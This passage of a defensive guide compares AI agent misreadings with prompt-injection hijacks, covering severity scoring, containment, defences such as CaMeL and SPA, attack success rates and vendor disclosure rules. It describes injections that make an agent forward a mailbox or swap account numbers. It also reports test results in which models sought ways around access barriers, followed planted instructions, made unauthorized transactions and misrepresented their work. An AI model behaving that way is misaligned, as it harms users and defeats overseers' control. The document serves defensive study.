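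Ordinary software has already caused losses like this. In late July 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital began installing new trading software on its servers in stages, but left old code on one of them. The old code was no longer connected to the count of shares already traded, so on 1 August it kept sending orders when it should have stopped. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over 460 million dollars. No attacker was involved, and the trades needed no human approval. The case predates AI agents, but an agent with a wrong figure in its context could similarly send bad orders to a trading system.

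A hijack can also be fairly harmless. If planted text takes over an agent that reads public web pages and can only write a summary for an editor, the agent has no private data to steal and no money to send. A plausible error in one of its summaries could do more damage if the editor publishes it to a million readers.

With 5 harms of 12,600 each, one week of errors does as much harm as four hijacked agents that can each reach 15,750. Without human checks, that last figure rises to 157,500. If each agent can reach more than the relevant figure, a hijack is the larger danger. This compares a week of errors with one planted document, and an attacker may well plant several.

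### Severity scores

Security teams usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 maintained by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. In version 3.1, scorers rate how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw, based on where the attack can come from, how difficult it is, and what privileges or help from a user it requires. They also rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability, and decide whether the damage spreads from the vulnerable component to others.

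For the forwarded mailbox, an attacker can send the invoice from anywhere, without an account and without anyone clicking a link. If the attack causes a high loss of confidentiality and no other harm, the formula gives 7.5 when the damage stays within one component and 8.6 when it spreads to another. Adding a slight loss of integrity raises the 8.6 to 9.3. EchoLeak's two published scores, 7.5 and 9.3, match the lowest and highest of these results. Scorers can therefore differ by nearly two points over the same flaw, depending partly on where they think the vulnerable component ends. That boundary is hard to draw for an agent whose credentials give it access to other systems. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaces the yes-or-no choice about whether damage spreads with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to others.

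The CVSS base score describes only the flaw, so it is the same whether the agent can read one mailbox or a thousand. A company can adjust for this with CVSS's optional environmental ratings.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for what is distinctive about agents. In version 0.5, a 2025 draft, scorers rate ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, including autonomy, access to tools, persistent memory and interaction with other agents. They average the total with the CVSS score, then multiply by a factor that is highest when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the invoice agent's features total 5.5, its CVSS score is 8.6 and the factor is 1, the result is 7.05. Connecting the agent to every other agent the company runs would raise its rating for interaction with other agents from 0 to 1, and the result would become 7.55. Half a point is very little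 for a change that could multiply the number of exposed agents by 50 with permissions like AgentCore's old default.

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS suits the misread total. Half of the CVSS ratings concern an attacker's access and effort, and here there was no attacker. Scoring the error as if it were an easy remote attack with a limited loss of integrity gives 5.3, but the score doesn't include how often the reader misreads totals or how many payments go out unchecked. AIVSS starts from the CVSS score, so it has the same gap. It also rates the agent's autonomy and memory, which do make wrong outputs more dangerous, but those ratings would be the same for a misreading and a hijack because they describe the agent.

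For a wrong output, the company should record how many outputs were affected, the error rate, the share of outputs used without checking, and the typical cost of an error. Software vendors' severity rules for bug reports do not measure a customer's losses.

### Containing the damage

After a hijack, the first task is to cut off access. The order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the agent, and save its trace and memory before changing anything.
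2. Revoke every credential that the agent held or could read. Stopping the agent does not disable copies that an attacker has already taken.
3. Remove the planted entries from its memory, along with anything it saved after reading them that the company cannot verify. An attacker whose credentials still work could simply write the entries again, so this has to come after the revocation.
4. Find every other agent that read the same document, received messages from the compromised agent or had a memory that its credentials could alter. Repeat the steps for each one that shows signs of compromise.

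The company should test that the old credentials no longer work. Cline, for example, deleted the wrong credential and left the stolen one active. Replacing a password may not cancel temporary credentials already issued, but on AWS an administrator can add a rule that rejects those issued before a given time. After the tool flaw that could leak stored credentials, AWS advised operators who had configured such credentials on affected versions to replace them as a precaution.

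None of this would recover the 12,600 the company overpaid. When an output is wrong, the company should stop anyone from relying on it and on similar ones. It should hold pending payments, ask the bank or the supplier to return the money, and correct the ledger. It also has to correct whatever people or agents derived from the wrong figure, such as the cash forecast, and tell those who received it. If the defect is in a vendor's document reader, the company should tell the vendor, because other customers may be making the same overpayments.

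Checking all 50,000 outputs from a week by hand to find the other wrong ones would be impractical, but a second document reader can narrow the search. Suppose 50 of the outputs are wrong, and the second reader disagrees with the first on 95% of those and on 1% of the correct ones. That would leave about 547 outputs to check, including 47 or 48 of the wrong ones. A clerk could start with the largest payments and with bills in the layout that caused the original error. The second reader would miss two or three wrong outputs, so the bookkeeper should still compare suppliers' statements at the end of the month.

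A forged invoice calls for parts of both responses. The company should try to recall the payment, block the fraudster's account number and search for earlier payments to it. It should also delete the number from the agent's memory, or the agent may use it again to pay a genuine bill. If the trace shows that the agent did nothing else unusual, there is less reason to revoke its credentials.

Until the company knows the type of error, it should hold the pending payments and treat the incident as a possible hijack. Replacing credentials that nobody stole takes a few hours of work and may make some bills late, whereas a thief can keep using stolen credentials as long as they remain valid.

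## Choosing fixes that match the error

After emergency measures end an incident, the company needs a repair that makes a repeat less likely when the agent goes back to paying invoices. If the document reader misread a total, the repair has to make wrong values rarer or catch them before the bank relies on them. If a planted line took over the agent, the repair has to keep content the agent reads from determining its actions. The two repairs can conflict, because giving an agent more sources to read may improve its accuracy but also gives an attacker more places to plant text.

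### Checking content before anyone relies on it

Grounding means having a model base its answer on documents it has just retrieved instead of on what it learned in training. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, reports an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for that model's "Thinking" version, and a lower rate when the model could browse the web. When the invoice agent writes a market report, it could attach a source passage to every figure and quotation, and an ordinary program could confirm that the passage contains them. This check would probably have caught the invented court quotation in Deloitte's report. It can't show whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it, so someone still has to read the important passages.

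Grounding would not have prevented the overpayment. The agent already took its figure from a source, the document reader's text, and that text was wrong. The company needs a check that is unlikely to repeat the same mistake:

- Add up the line items and the tax, and compare the sum with the total.
- Compare the total in figures with the total in words, if the document has both. This would have exposed GLM-OCR's wrong digit on the bill of lading.
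- Run a second document reader on the original page.
- Compare the total with the purchase order, which the company wrote itself.

The purchase order is the strongest check because it does not come from the invoice, and it also reveals when a supplier has billed too much. Some bills, such as those for electricity, have no purchase order, so the company has to rely on the other checks.

### Why models guess

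Developers can also train a model to say when it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models so often guess instead. They start with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

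Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points more on average than abstaining, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores trains it to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

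*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The invoice agent's threshold should depend on what its mistakes cost. If a query to the clerk costs 10 and a wrong payment costs 1,000 to put right, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%, so *t* is 0.99.

OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost all of them and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong. By the usual score, the share of questions answered correctly, o4-mini was slightly better, at 24% against 22%.

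Abstention works only when the model has some sign that it may be wrong. If the document reader returns a clean "14,000", the model has no such sign. The document reader would have to flag the smudged digit as uncertain, and the agent would have to pass that flag on to the clerk.

More recent models are better at admitting what they could not do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test in which models were given a task that needed web search while the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

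Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol in conversations that earlier users had flagged for a factual error. OpenAI warns that error rates on such hard cases are much higher than in ordinary use. The averages given in *GPT‑5.2* all date from 2025, and they fell from 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 12.7% and then 10.9% for its next two versions. The company can't use any of these figures to predict how often an agent will get a supplier's total wrong, so it has to measure that itself by comparing a random sample of payments with the original invoices.

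### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can counter hijacking by training the model to weigh instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from tools. Its training examples include tool results with conflicting instructions, where the right response is the one the model would have given if those instructions were absent. Wen and colleagues describe related methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that put the user's instruction and outside data in separate slots in the prompt and train the model to obey only the user's instruction.

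OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps writing new injections. The models have to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks, since a model that ignored everything it read would be useless.

Training needs no change to the software around the model, and the agent can still adapt its plan as it goes. But the invoice agent has to use the account number in an invoice and ignore the request to forward mail a few lines below. It has to do this even if the request's style influences the model more than its label does, as in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

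Astra is both more capable and more resistant to injection than Sol, although Wen and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following makes models easier to inject. Their claim may have been true of the models they had in mind. Training can evidently make successful attacks much rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail.

### Current attack success rates

How rare successful attacks are depends on who is attacking and how many attempts they get. The table combines results from OpenAI's system card with figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card.

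| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
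| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' security, drew its 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and control of a computer, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorized payments.

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would have a 3.1% chance of succeeding at least once. The rest of the gap presumably reflects different attacks and scenarios.

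Attempts are not really independent, though. If every screen-interface scenario had given an attacker a 17.8% chance per attempt, attackers would have succeeded in 86% of the scenarios within ten attempts. The actual figure was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been far harder to attack than others. A company should find out whether its own agent is more like the easy scenarios or the hard ones, because an average over both is a poor guide to either.

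The attacker's skill matters as much as the number of attempts. When OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on indirect injections against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while the humans found one in 13%, so a test with only human attackers would have made the model look much safer.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but no developer has reduced successful attacks to zero on every test. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in finding such attacks, but its claim fits with NIST's competition, in which people hijacked every model at least once.

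OpenAI also tested a situation like the one before the Hugging Face break-in. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

### CaMeL

Another approach is to design the software so that planted text can't change the agent's actions even if it fools the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

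1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program. The program finds the notes, extracts the address and the name, fetches the document and sends it. This model never receives the notes themselves.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When a line requires someone to make sense of text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns a value, such as an email address, which the interpreter stores for later lines.
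4. The interpreter attaches a record, called a capability, to each value. It states where the value came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool. A policy for sending mail might require that the recipient already has permission to read the document.

If someone plants an instruction to delete the user's files in the notes, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't delete anything, and the program has no line that deletes files. If someone instead replaces Bob's address with their own, the program runs as planned and tries to send the document to the wrong person, which only the policy in step 5 can stop.

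Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

### Compile-and-execute

AgentDojo's tools have names such as "send message", so a model can write a program before reading anything. A web browser offers only actions like clicking and scrolling, and a click on the same spot might open a product page or submit an order. Piet and colleagues therefore propose a version of this approach for web agents, called compile-and-execute. It depends on a trusted interface for each website, which lists functions such as "search the catalogue" or "add to cart" and documents their inputs and effects.

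A compiler, itself a language model, reads the user's request and the descriptions of these functions. It writes a program and may test and revise it using invented responses, never live content from the site. A deterministic interpreter then runs the program, which can no longer change. Where a step needs judgment, such as deciding whether a review is negative, the interpreter can get a value in a set format from a quarantined model. Content from the site can determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but can't add a new action.

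To see how many tasks fit this design, Piet and colleagues reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. One annotator judged whether each task's whole program could be written in advance, then all six annotators discussed the labels until they agreed. They judged that 699 tasks, or 81%, need only a static program with no model involved at run time. The other 161 need a quarantined model for some steps, and none requires the agent to make a new plan partway through.

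Nobody built an agent or ran it on these tasks. The annotators also assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy interface, which is far from true. WebArena's forum has an official interface of 16 functions, enough for only 33% of its 129 tasks. A developer can fill the gaps with code that operates the site's pages, but that code may break when the site changes. If a language model writes the code while reading live pages, a comment planted on one of them could corrupt the interface before the agent starts its first task.

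The finding that no task needs replanning also reflects the choice of tasks in WebArena. Its requests are specific, whereas people often give agents vague ones, such as dealing with everything in an inbox. The 81% is good evidence that many routine web tasks don't need an agent that decides each step as it goes, but it doesn't show that a working agent would complete 81% of them.

A fixed program is also brittle. If a user asks for "furnture", the program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, where an ordinary agent would correct the spelling and try again. Piet and colleagues suggest that the program should report the error, or let the compiler try again using only trusted information such as an error code. Handing the task to an ordinary agent would expose it to injections again, so they would allow this only with the user's consent and reduced permissions.

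### The invoice agent with a fixed program

The clerk's request to pay the invoices that arrive by email might compile to this:

```
for message in new_messages():
    if has_invoice(message):
        text = read_document(message.attachment)
        bill = extract(text, supplier, account, total)
        pay(bill.account, bill.total)
        report_to_clerk(bill)
```

The function `extract` calls the quarantined model, and the rest of the program is ordinary code. When `extract` processes the invoice with the planted line, it might return nonsense, but the program contains no code that forwards mail. The mailbox therefore stays private even if the planted line fully controls the model's output.

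The other two errors get through. If the document reader returns 14,000, `extract` copies it and the program pays 14,000. If a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name, the program pays the fraudster's account. A note that tells the quarantined model to substitute another account number could have the same effect, since the program has to accept whatever number the model returns. Piet and colleagues acknowledge this kind of manipulation and give the example of a program that approves a software change if a model judges the code valid. An attacker who fools the model gets the change approved but can't make the program do anything else.

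Two more rules, placed before the payment, deal with these cases:

```
        if bill.account != register[bill.supplier]:
            hold(bill); continue
        if bill.total != purchase_order(bill).total:
            hold(bill); continue
```

The first rule compares the account number with the company's supplier register and sends any mismatch to the clerk. This check works only if incoming mail can't change the register, so someone should confirm each new account number with the supplier by phone. The second rule catches the misread total. Neither rule depends on the fixed program, and the company could put both in front of an ordinary agent's payment tool.

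### Rules about where values may go

Writing a rule for every value in every tool is laborious, so some designs apply one general rule to all of them. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, gives every value two labels, one for how secret it is and one for how much the system may trust it. The labels follow the value through the plan. SPA rejects the plan before running it if an untrusted value would control an action that requires trust, or if secret information would reach someone not permitted to receive it. Saved values keep their labels, so an account number taken from a stranger's email on Wednesday is still untrusted on Friday.

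The secrecy rule also helps when there is no attack. If the planner chose on its own to send the company's correspondence to an outside bookkeeping service, SPA could still reject the plan, because it checks the destination regardless of why the planner chose it.

Agents complete fewer tasks under the trust rule. Under one type of attack, SPA reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But switching the rules on also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the first and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the second. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to plans in which an important action has to use outside information. For example, a strict rule would block every invoice payment, because the account number and amount always come from the supplier.

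CaMeL's policies can be more specific, for instance by accepting an account number only if it comes from the supplier register. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, would put such rules in the database, so that they apply to every agent that uses it. Their prototype, FlowGuard, can restrict how a record changes. In their example, a user account can change from "created" only to "verified", and they name paying invoices as another use. A company could allow an invoice to become "paid" only if its current status is "approved". The database would reject a second payment or an unapproved one, whether the agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction. The payment tool would have to check that record before it sends money, because rejecting a database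 entry doesn't stop the bank from paying. FlowGuard added almost no delay to most test queries, but it is early work and does not yet cover agents that also use tools outside the database.

AGENTSYS, from Wen and colleagues, is less rigid than a fixed program. The main agent still chooses each next step, but it gives each tool call to a worker agent with a separate context. The worker reads the raw text and returns only values in an agreed format. This isolation alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and extra checks reduced it to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% without the defence. A company that can't write its tasks down in advance may do better to accept a small remaining risk, with no loss in completed tasks, than to adopt a strict rule that blocks half its work. A misread total would still reach the main agent, because a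 wrong figure such as 14,000 is still a valid number.

### Measures that help with both errors

Narrow permissions limit the harm whatever the cause. If the agent may send mail only to the clerk and to known suppliers, a planted line can't make it send the mailbox to a stranger's address. A limit of 5,000 per payment would stop both an accidental payment of 14,000 and an attacker who tries to empty the account. It would not stop a payment of 1,400 to a forger, so the company still needs the supplier register.

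The bank or the mail server should enforce these limits, because an agent may try to get around a restriction. OpenAI tested how its models react after hitting a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations without OpenAI's usual safeguards, but the results show why withholding a permission is more reliable than telling the agent in the prompt not to do something.

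The next measure is asking the user to confirm irreversible steps. OpenAI tested a written policy on when the model should stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. The tasks used simulated workplace software and included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. The table shows how often two models caused harmful outcomes.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
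|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy greatly reduced Sol's unauthorized transactions and made less difference to Astra, which was already more careful. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. Since the policy is only text in the prompt, the model has to recognize that a step needs approval, and it may not do so when the step would leak data. Software that holds every payment to a new account doesn't rely on the model's judgment.

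The agent should ask for approval only in selected cases. Summers and colleagues warn that people tire of constant requests, and Piet and colleagues expect people to approve them out of habit. The invoice agent could ask only about new accounts, totals that differ from the purchase order, and mail to unfamiliar addresses. If it pays 200 bills a day and 5% meet one of these conditions, the clerk reviews ten. Each request should show the original page beside the payment details. If it shows only the agent's summary beside them, the clerk will see "14,000" in both places and approve the payment.

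The company can make some actions reversible by scheduling payments for the next morning, holding mail to outsiders for an hour and keeping deleted records for a month. A delay helps only if someone checks the action during it, and the company can't retrieve an email once a stranger has copied it. Confirmation is therefore most important for disclosures, while the ability to undo is better suited to payments and deletions.

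### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose the company mistakes the hijacking for a misreading and buys a better document reader. The new reader does nothing about the planted line and may make matters worse by picking up small print that the old one skipped. Meanwhile, the attacker can keep sending invoices. If one arrives every week and each has a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%.

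The opposite mistake, treating a misreading as an attack, can cost as much. The company may accuse an honest supplier of fraud and rebuild the agent around a fixed program. That program will still pay misread totals, which cost 63,000 a week in the earlier example, and the company will also have paid for the redesign. With rules as strict as SPA's, the agent may also complete only about half as many tasks as before.

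If a forged invoice contains no instruction, the right fix is to check it against the supplier register. A more accurate document reader or a model that better resists injected instructions would not help. If the agent does something unprompted, such as sending correspondence to an outside bookkeeping service, the company needs to narrow the agent's permissions and require confirmation before it acts. Filtering incoming text would not prevent the error, because no text caused it.

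While the cause is still "not known", the company can begin with the permissions, the register and the purchase-order check. These cost little compared with a redesign, and the company will want them whatever the cause turns out to be.

### Testing whether a fix works

Nobody chooses which totals the document reader gets wrong, so average-case testing suits misreadings. The company can run the repaired reader on a random sample of past invoices and count the errors. If it finds none in 3,000, the 95% Wilson interval for the true error rate lies below 0.13%. That estimate holds as long as future invoices resemble past ones, so the company should test again when a large supplier changes its layout.

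The same count is much weaker evidence for planted text, because even if 3,000 known injections all fail, an attacker can study the defence and write a new injection. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them, yet Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios. A worst-case test has to let the attacker adapt. OpenAI scores some of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) this way, counting the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attempts. A company that reads "99.79% resistance" in a vendor's material should ask how many attempts that covers, what the attacker knew about the defence, and whether the test used tools like the company's own.

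When a design uses a fixed program, an auditor can get part of the proof by reading the code. The auditor can confirm that the invoice program contains no call that forwards mail, and no injection will change that as long as the interpreter and the tools work as documented. The values that `extract` returns still need testing. The company should run it on ordinary invoices to measure how often it gets the total wrong, and then have a skilled tester try to make it return a false account number that passes the check against the register.

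## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

After choosing a repair, the company has to decide whom to tell. It can report the overpayment to the supplier and the document reader's vendor at once, because keeping a misread total secret rarely protects anyone. It should be more careful about disclosing the forwarded mailbox. The people whose emails leaked should be told soon, but publishing the planted line would give other criminals a working attack before the agent's vendor could respond.

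Vendors already treat the two kinds of error differently in their reporting rules. They separate security breaches from "content issues", their term for complaints about what a model writes or draws.

### Three vendors' rules

Microsoft publishes a "bug bar", a guide that its security staff use to rate reported flaws. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to important. By this guide, a flaw that let instructions in small print make an agent forward a user's mailbox would be critical. Microsoft doesn't give content issues a severity rating. It decides only whether each one is in scope for investigation, considering factors such as how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available.

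Google announced a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Its top category covers attacks that "modify the state of the victim's account or data", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google pays up to 20,000 dollars for a report of such an attack on a main product such as Search or Gemini, and up to 15,000 for a report of a way to steal sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses can raise a payment to 30,000. Google doesn't pay for content complaints, which go through each product's feedback function. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this function records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model.

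SecurityWeek also reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, but this can be true only of direct ones, which people type into their own sessions. The qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker. Google made the same distinction in 2023, when it accepted injections that victims cannot see and that change their accounts, but rejected jailbreaks and false answers in a person's own session. If Google had made the invoice agent, the planted line would therefore qualify, but the same words typed by the clerk would not.

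OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that do not meet the criteria of its older security programme. It accepts reports of attacks in which outside text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The programme also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. Since that category doesn't require an attacker, it could include an unprompted harmful action, such as sending a company's correspondence to an outside bookkeeping service.

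Other vendors follow a similar pattern when they address AI at all. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those policies put some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
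|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when the report described it by the security rule it breaks. A report titled "outsider can read a customer's mailbox" may therefore be accepted more readily than one titled "prompt injection", even if both describe the same attack. Vendors may also accept reports of AI flaws when their policies don't mention AI. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding agent, patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention AI flaws.

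### Why vendors separate them

One reason is that a security flaw can usually be removed by a particular change. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contrast security loopholes, which require a fix, with abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A vendor can stop an agent from sending mail to unknown addresses by changing a few lines of code, but it has no comparable way to stop a model from inventing references.

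Reports can also be hard to reproduce. In its first year of accepting reports about generative AI, Google received more than 140, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when staff cannot reproduce a report, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred tries. They would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that rare. If it occurs half the time, five tries give a 97% chance.

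OpenAI's threshold makes reports practical to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works 10% of the time is far below the threshold, yet an attacker who sends ten invoices containing it has about a 65% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A company that finds a harmful but unreliable attack should report it anyway and not expect a reward.

Replays provide the evidence that OpenAI asks for. In the invented example, the agent forwarded the mailbox in 17 of 20 replays, so the whole 95% interval lies above the 50% threshold. With 14 successes the interval would begin at 48%, so a reporter with only 20 runs needs at least 15 successes to show that the true rate exceeds the threshold. The reporter should also include the failures, because a screen recording of one success can't establish a rate.

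Google has other reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the person who types it, and there may be no limit to how many work on any model. Staff also have trouble deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same bug, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. Brown and Jaycox do not regard jailbreaks as harmless, though, and planned grants for research into them.

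### When an embargo protects users

An embargo is a period in which the finder and the vendor keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. It helps users if attackers could exploit the details and the vendor can act before attackers find the flaw themselves. The finders of EchoLeak kept it private for about five months, until Microsoft had deployed its fix. An embargo on a false answer harms users, because they go on relying on the answer while the vendor works on a fix.

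Planted text is unusually easy to reuse. An attacker exploiting a memory bug has to adapt a published description to a particular program, but anyone can paste a published injection into an invoice. The company can avoid much of this danger by publishing the mechanism ("small print in an attached document caused the agent to forward mail") and giving the exact wording only to the vendor.

Some corrupted-output errors also need an embargo. If a document reader adds a zero to totals in one layout, a dishonest supplier who hears of it can start using that layout. If a company publishes the package names that a model often invents, attackers can register them. In both cases the company should first tell someone who can prevent the abuse, such as the reader's vendor or the package registry, and warn affected customers without explaining how to exploit the error.

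Secrecy can also last too long. The intruder attacked Cline while Khan was still waiting for a useful reply to a private report, and Cline removed the agent only after Khan published the flaw. The embargo had protected nobody, because Cline was not using it to prepare a fix. Google's policy, which Brown and Jaycox summarize as "we buy bugs, not silence", requires reasonable notice before disclosure as a condition of any reward but does not try to control what researchers eventually publish.

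For a hijack, the finder and the vendor may disagree about what counts as a fix. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, argues that the number of possible injections is infinite and nobody can block them as a class. If so, an embargo that lasts until the model is immune would never end. A more realistic embargo ends when the vendor has closed the particular route to harm, for example by removing a permission. Willison (2025) describes a case in which even that was uncertain. The browser maker Brave published injection attacks on AI browsers, including one that made an agent open the user's email and leak the title of a message, but its post left it unclear whether the vendors had fixed the flaws.

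A company that reports a hijack should propose a publication date in its first message. Ninety days' notice is common in software security. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company should warn other users much sooner and at least tell them which function to turn off.

### Where false answers and planted values fit

The misread total doesn't clearly fit these rules. Microsoft's list of content issues includes false or incomplete content, but only if someone created it "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". The other categories mostly concern dangerous, hateful or sexual material and unfair treatment. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, from 2023, explains that finding an incorrect output is not the same as finding a vulnerability. The company should treat the overpayment as an ordinary product defect and send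 the vendor's support team the original page, the reader's text and the software version. Telling the people who relied on the wrong figure is more urgent, since the company may have to compensate them, as Air Canada did.

Planted values are harder to place, because the answer depends on how the value got into the payment:

- *A forged invoice shows the fraudster's account number and contains no instruction.* The agent read the page correctly, so the vendor has little to fix. This is fraud, and the company should report it to its bank, the real supplier and the police.
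- *A note tells the agent to replace the supplier's account number with another.* This is a prompt injection with a security impact. A payment in the company's name would probably count as a privileged action under Microsoft's guide and as a change to the victim's account or data under Google's.
- *Text invisible to a person makes the reader return 14,000 for a printed 1,400.* Microsoft calls this kind of attack input perturbation. Its 2023 explanation requires the altered input to produce a wrong output consistently and with a demonstrable security impact.
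- *A brochure puts a note in the agent's memory that favours one courier.* The eventual harm is only a biased recommendation, but Google's programme covers lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, so the altered memory might qualify.

Under the 2023 explanation, injecting irrelevant information is not a vulnerability, but injecting a command that makes the model perform a completely different task is. A false account number is neither irrelevant nor a command, so in such cases reporters should describe the consequence, an unauthorized payment, and let the vendor choose the category.

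If the company does not yet know whether a planted line or a misreading caused the harm, it should use the private security channel. At worst, the security team is likely to reject the report or pass it on, as OpenAI's teams pass reports between their two programmes. A hijack reported through a feedback button could wait in a queue of complaints about rude or inaccurate answers.

### CVE numbers for prompt injection

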